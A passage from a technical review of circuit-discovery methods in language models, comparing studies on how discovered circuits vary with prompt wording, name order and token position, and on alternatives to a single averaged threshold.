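The method gets all the activations from a single forward pass, so it needs no patching or counterfactual prompt. Tracing a prompt takes 5 to 10 seconds on CPUs for GPT-2 small and about a minute on a GPU for Gemma-2 2B.

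The method still has a threshold, τ, which Franco and colleagues set with a rule of thumb for each model and dataset. It includes a head in the circuit if the head influenced where a later head attended or directly raised the answer's logit, but ablating that head might still barely change the output. The method also doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer to write its signal, so it can miss heads that act through MLP layers.

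### Families of IOI circuits

Franco and colleagues applied ACC++ to 3,000 IOI prompts, made from 15 wordings and two name orders. In one order the indirect object comes first ("Mary and John ... John gave"), and in the other, second ("John and Mary ... John gave"). They traced every prompt that the model completed correctly and grouped the resulting circuits by overlap.

GPT-2 small's circuits split cleanly into two groups, one for each name order, and the wording made little difference. Pythia-160M's circuits grouped mainly by wording. Gemma-2 2B's circuits did not closely follow either name order or wording, so sorting its prompts by template would not have separated its circuits.

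Franco and colleagues compared one typical GPT-2 small circuit from each group. Induction head 5.9 received almost the same signals in both circuits, but name mover 9.9 received very different inputs. When the indirect object comes second, four heads mark it with a signal that an automatic labelling system described as "second item in a parallel pair". S-inhibition head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the end of the sentence, which leads 9.9 to attend to the right name. When the indirect object comes first, 9.9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure.

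A per-head threshold could reasonably keep 5.9 and 9.9 for both name orders. Heads 3.2 and 4.7, neither of which is in the published circuit, are more worrying because 3.2 received nearly the same signals in one order as 4.7 did in the other. If each does the same job on half the prompts, averaging would halve both scores, as in the example above. This is only a possibility, because the comparison uses one prompt from each group and matches the heads' inputs, not their ablation effects.

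The groups also depend on how the circuits are described. Franco and colleagues found the clearest groups when they described each circuit by its edges and the direction each edge used, which gives 658,944 possible items in GPT-2 small. The groups were less distinct when they listed only which of the model's 156 heads and MLP layers each circuit contained.

Two of the Pythia wordings show how circuits can differ while using mostly the same heads. One sentence has people "working at the store" and the other "commuting to the station". Most heads did the same thing in both, on the corresponding words. One difference was that head 4.5 acted an extra time in the second sentence, perhaps because it contains "to" twice. Similarly, when Franco and colleagues translated IOI prompts into Spanish, French and Portuguese, the multilingual model mGPT used mostly the same components as in English, but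 some of the signals between them were specific to one language.

### Template groups with almost no shared edges

The strongest evidence of prompt dependence comes from Wu, Tonin and Cevher's *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026). They studied subject-verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The book on the table" with a singular verb. They scored every edge in GPT-2 small on each of 1,000 sentences from several templates, then built a circuit for each sentence.

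The templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost no edges across groups. Circuits also varied by template on the IOI and Greater-Than tasks, and in Pythia-160M as well as GPT-2 small. Wu, Tonin and Cevher conclude that nobody may ever find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase it in countless ways. In one test, they tried to encourage plural verbs by patching a circuit found on one sentence into the model's run on another, but the model favoured singular verbs instead.

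Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the split, because circuits from the same template were very similar in most cases. Still, when the researchers drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a set of about 10,000, each sample gave a somewhat different circuit, even within one template.

They reduced this resampling variance with a new score, CEAP. The usual method, EAP-IG, moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in small steps, averages the gradients along the way, and multiplies that average by the edge's total change in activation. CEAP instead multiplies each step's gradient by the change in activation during that step. Suppose the gradient is 2 in the first of two steps and 0 in the second, and the activation rises by 1 only in the second step. EAP-IG gives the edge a score of 1, while CEAP gives it 0 because the activation changed only in the step where it had no effect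 on the output. The circuits from CEAP agreed across samples about as well as those from EAP-IG, and often better, but a better score can't remove disagreement between templates for which the model uses different circuits.

These overlap figures count edges, so they don't show how much a list of heads would change. Two circuits can share no edges and still contain the same heads. For example, head A could feed head C and head B feed head D on one template, while A feeds D and B feeds C on the other. A per-head threshold could select all four heads on both templates.

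### Evidence for a stable core

Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found much more agreement between wordings. They asked models to rate text from 1 to 5 and used edge attribution to find the most important edges. They then reworded the instruction and traced the circuit again. In one case, they changed the question "how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" to a request to rate the sentence's acceptability.

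When Qwen2.5-7B rated whether one sentence follows from another, rewording the instruction changed the circuit no more than changing the examples did. The top 200 edges before and after rewording had a Jaccard index of 74.9%, compared with 65% to 70% for circuits from two random halves of the original data. If each list has 200 edges, the circuits before and after rewording shared about 171, and those from the two halves shared about 158 to 165.

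The other cases are less reassuring. The next table gives the overlap for the top 100 edges on all three tasks the researchers reworded. For the third column, they also renamed labels in the prompt, such as changing "Sentence:" to "Input:".

| Model and task | Instruction reworded | Labels renamed too | Two halves of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, grammar | 67.6% | 50.0% | 75.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, similarity of two sentences | 59.6% | 31.6% | 75.2% |
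| Qwen2.5-7B, whether one sentence follows | 74.0% | 48.2% | 61.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B, grammar | 56.2% | 34.1% | 34.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B, similarity of two sentences | 59.4% | 45.6% | 77.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B, whether one sentence follows | 53.6% | 43.1% | 64.8% |

In four of the six cases, rewording the prompts reduced the overlap between circuits more than splitting the data in half did, even though the halves had fewer examples, which should have made their circuits noisier and lowered their overlap. Wording therefore seems to matter beyond sampling noise in most of these cases. Much of the circuit still stays the same after rewording, whereas random sets of edges would overlap by less than 7%.

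Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, also found a shared core, this time on the IOI task. They picked one prompt at random and compared its circuit in GPT-2 small with circuits from other IOI prompts and with a circuit averaged over 1,000 prompts. Each circuit had 500 edges, and 66 edges appeared in all of them. Two random sets of 500 edges would share about eight.

Still, 66 edges are only 13% of each circuit. If two circuits shared only those edges, their Jaccard index would be 7%. Pairs of circuits may well have shared many more, but 66 shared edges don't rule out a lot of variation.

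*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) describes a similar mixture in circuits for concepts such as toxicity and sentiment. Across 100 prompts for each concept, a small set of features recurred, while the less important parts of the circuits varied.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement arises because some comparisons use edges and others use heads. Franco and colleagues' groups became less distinct when the researchers ignored the edges. In Feldhus and colleagues' tests, lists of components overlapped more than lists of edges in all 12 comparisons at the top-100 cut-off. Component overlap was 58% to 83% after rewording and 51% to 66% after renaming the labels as well. A list of heads is therefore probably more stable than the most striking edge results suggest, but it still changes with the prompt.

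How much the important heads change also depends on the kind of prompt change. Rewording an instruction doesn't change the text being judged, whereas reversing the names in an IOI sentence moves the answer to a different place. Renaming the labels had a larger effect than rewording the instruction, perhaps because the labels mark where each piece of text begins. But Pythia-160M's circuits differed even between similar wordings, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that edge attribution patching found different IOI circuits when only the names changed.

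The number of edges selected has a less consistent effect. When Feldhus and colleagues renamed the labels in Qwen2.5-7B's similarity task, the overlap was 17.7% for the top 50 edges and 42.4% for the top 200. This suggests that the order near the top changed more than the wider set of important edges. When they reworded the instruction in Gemma-3-12B's task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the overlap was about 54% at every size.

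The studies also differ in how much they average. Feldhus and colleagues combined scores from many examples before choosing edges, which removes noise but hides differences between prompts. The other three studies built circuits for single prompts, so some of the variation they found may be noise. None of the four studies changed all these factors one at a time, so we can't say exactly how much each contributes.

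### Heads that matter at only one position

A head's effect can also vary between tokens in the same prompt. In the IOI task, induction heads act at the second "John", while S-inhibition heads act at the end of the sentence. A single score for the whole prompt combines a component's contributions at every position. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, describe two errors this can cause, using examples like these:

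| Edge | Score at position 1 | Score at position 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

Edge A has by far the largest effects, but they cancel when summed, so any positive threshold on the sum drops it and lowers recall. Edge C has a larger effect at its one important position than D has anywhere, but D ranks higher because it has a moderate effect at both positions. This can lower precision by selecting edges that matter a little in many places.

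Haklay and colleagues checked how often this happens by ranking GPT-2 small's edges on the IOI task in different ways. Allowing scores to cancel between positions changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, while using the same ranking method on different samples of prompts changed only 3.9%. They found a similar gap, 17.5% against 3.6%, when they compared summing the absolute scores over positions with taking the largest.

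Haklay and colleagues' method, PEAP, scores each edge separately at each position, as well as the connections through which a head carries information from one position to another. On the Greater-Than task, it reached similar faithfulness with far fewer edges than a method that ignores position. Some of that reduction is automatic, because a circuit that ignores position has to include each edge at every token. They report the improvement as a gain in precision and recall, but their main tests measure faithfulness at different circuit sizes, not agreement with a reference circuit.

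Combining position-specific scores across prompts requires knowing which positions correspond. This is easy if every prompt has the same length and structure. For other datasets, Haklay and colleagues use a schema that divides each prompt into labelled spans, so that "war" and "Black Plague" can both count as the subject. A language model can write and apply the schema. The resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from schemas written by people, provided the language model was also given information about which tokens mattered most to the model under study.

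A schema's spans must come in the same order in every prompt, so a schema that labels the IOI names by role can't cover both name orders. Name order is the change that split GPT-2 small's circuits into two groups.

### Alternatives to one averaged threshold

One alternative is to change how the scores from different prompts are combined. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) tests the same fact in several phrasings and combines each feature's scores with a power mean:

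Combined score = ((1/m) Σ Φ(p)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here m is the number of phrasings and Φ(p) is the score on phrasing p. Setting ρ = 1 gives the ordinary average. Setting ρ = ½ favours features that matter on most phrasings, which *Circuit-Diff* calls breadth, and setting ρ = 2 favours features with a strong effect on any one phrasing, which it calls peak. The next table applies these formulas to the two heads from the start of this section.

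| Measure | Effects of 0.9 and 0 | Effects of 0.45 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Breadth (ρ = ½) | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Peak (ρ = 2) | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Share of prompts with an effect above 0.3 | 50% | 100% |

A threshold of 0.3 on breadth would keep only the steady head, and a threshold of 0.5 on peak would keep only the template-specific one. Once the researcher has the separate scores, calculating both breadth and peak takes almost no extra computation. However, noise can push a feature over the peak threshold, since a single unusually high measurement is enough. *Circuit-Diff* discards features that move in opposite directions on different phrasings, so it would miss a component that helps on one phrasing and hurts on another.

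Resampling is a way to test whether a score is reliable. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* draws repeated samples from the same prompts, with replacement, and calculates an edge's score on each. It keeps the edge only if the interval

μ ± zσ/√B

lies entirely beyond a threshold, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores over B samples, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. This interval is too narrow. The standard deviation σ already measures the uncertainty of an average over the prompts, so dividing it by √B makes the edge look more certain each time the researcher runs another resample, even without new data. With 100 resamples, the interval is a tenth of its proper width.

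A researcher can also count how often each component is selected. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) did this for edges in image models, calling an edge stable if it appeared in more than 90% of repeated runs, borderline at 50% to 90%, and unstable below that. The circuits became more stable with more images. Parekh counted edges across different pruning settings and kept only those that appeared in all of them. This makes the result depend less on an arbitrary choice of setting, but a strict rule also leaves out more of the circuit.

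The count can miss a head's dependence on the prompt if every repeated run uses the same mix of prompts. With an even mix of the two templates, the head with effects of 0.9 and 0 averages about 0.45, so it will pass a threshold of 0.3 almost every time and fail a threshold of 0.5 almost every time. It looks stable in both cases. Counting over individual prompts gives a pass rate of 50%, and counting separately for each template gives 100% and 0%, which shows that the head's effect depends on the template.

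But scores for individual prompts are noisy. In Wu and Barez's IOI tests, circuits of 1,000 edges found from a single prompt recovered on average less than half of GPT-2 small's performance on that prompt. A circuit of the same size built from averaged scores recovered about 65% of its performance on the whole dataset. In the comparison of 500-edge circuits, relying on the original prompt alone would have missed 23 edges that were in all the other circuits.

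They solve this by finding a circuit for the prompt and for each of nine paraphrases, then keeping the one that best reproduces the model's answer to the original. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, circuits with 1.3% of the edges in a small Llama model scored about 0.6 out of 1 for faithfulness. Circuits found from the original question alone needed about 52% of the edges to do as well. Averaging the edge scores from all ten versions was no better than using the original question alone, perhaps because it lowered the scores of edges that mattered only for that question.

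This approach requires ten rounds of scoring for every prompt, then ten more model runs to test the circuits at each size. Choosing the best of ten also favours circuits that reproduce the answer by luck. Wu and Barez take the 66 shared edges as evidence that the method finds variants of one mechanism, although those edges come from a single prompt.

Even a single-prompt circuit can be difficult to check, because the divisor in the faithfulness formula is close to zero if corrupting the prompt barely changes the model's performance. In one of Wu, Tonin and Cevher's examples, the error was 0.27 with 31 edges and rose to about 80 when they added more edges, mainly because the divisor was tiny. Wu and Barez avoid such extreme values by limiting their score to between 0 and 1, but then a score of 0 doesn't show how far off the circuit was.

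Averaging within each template is a compromise that takes less work. It removes much of the noise without mixing a head's effects on different templates, and ordinary ablation scores are enough. But the researcher needs enough prompts for every template and has to guess which differences between prompts matter. Name order would have been a good guess for GPT-2 small but a poor one for Pythia-160M. For Gemma-2 2B, the researcher might first have to trace the circuits for individual prompts, then group the prompts by circuit.
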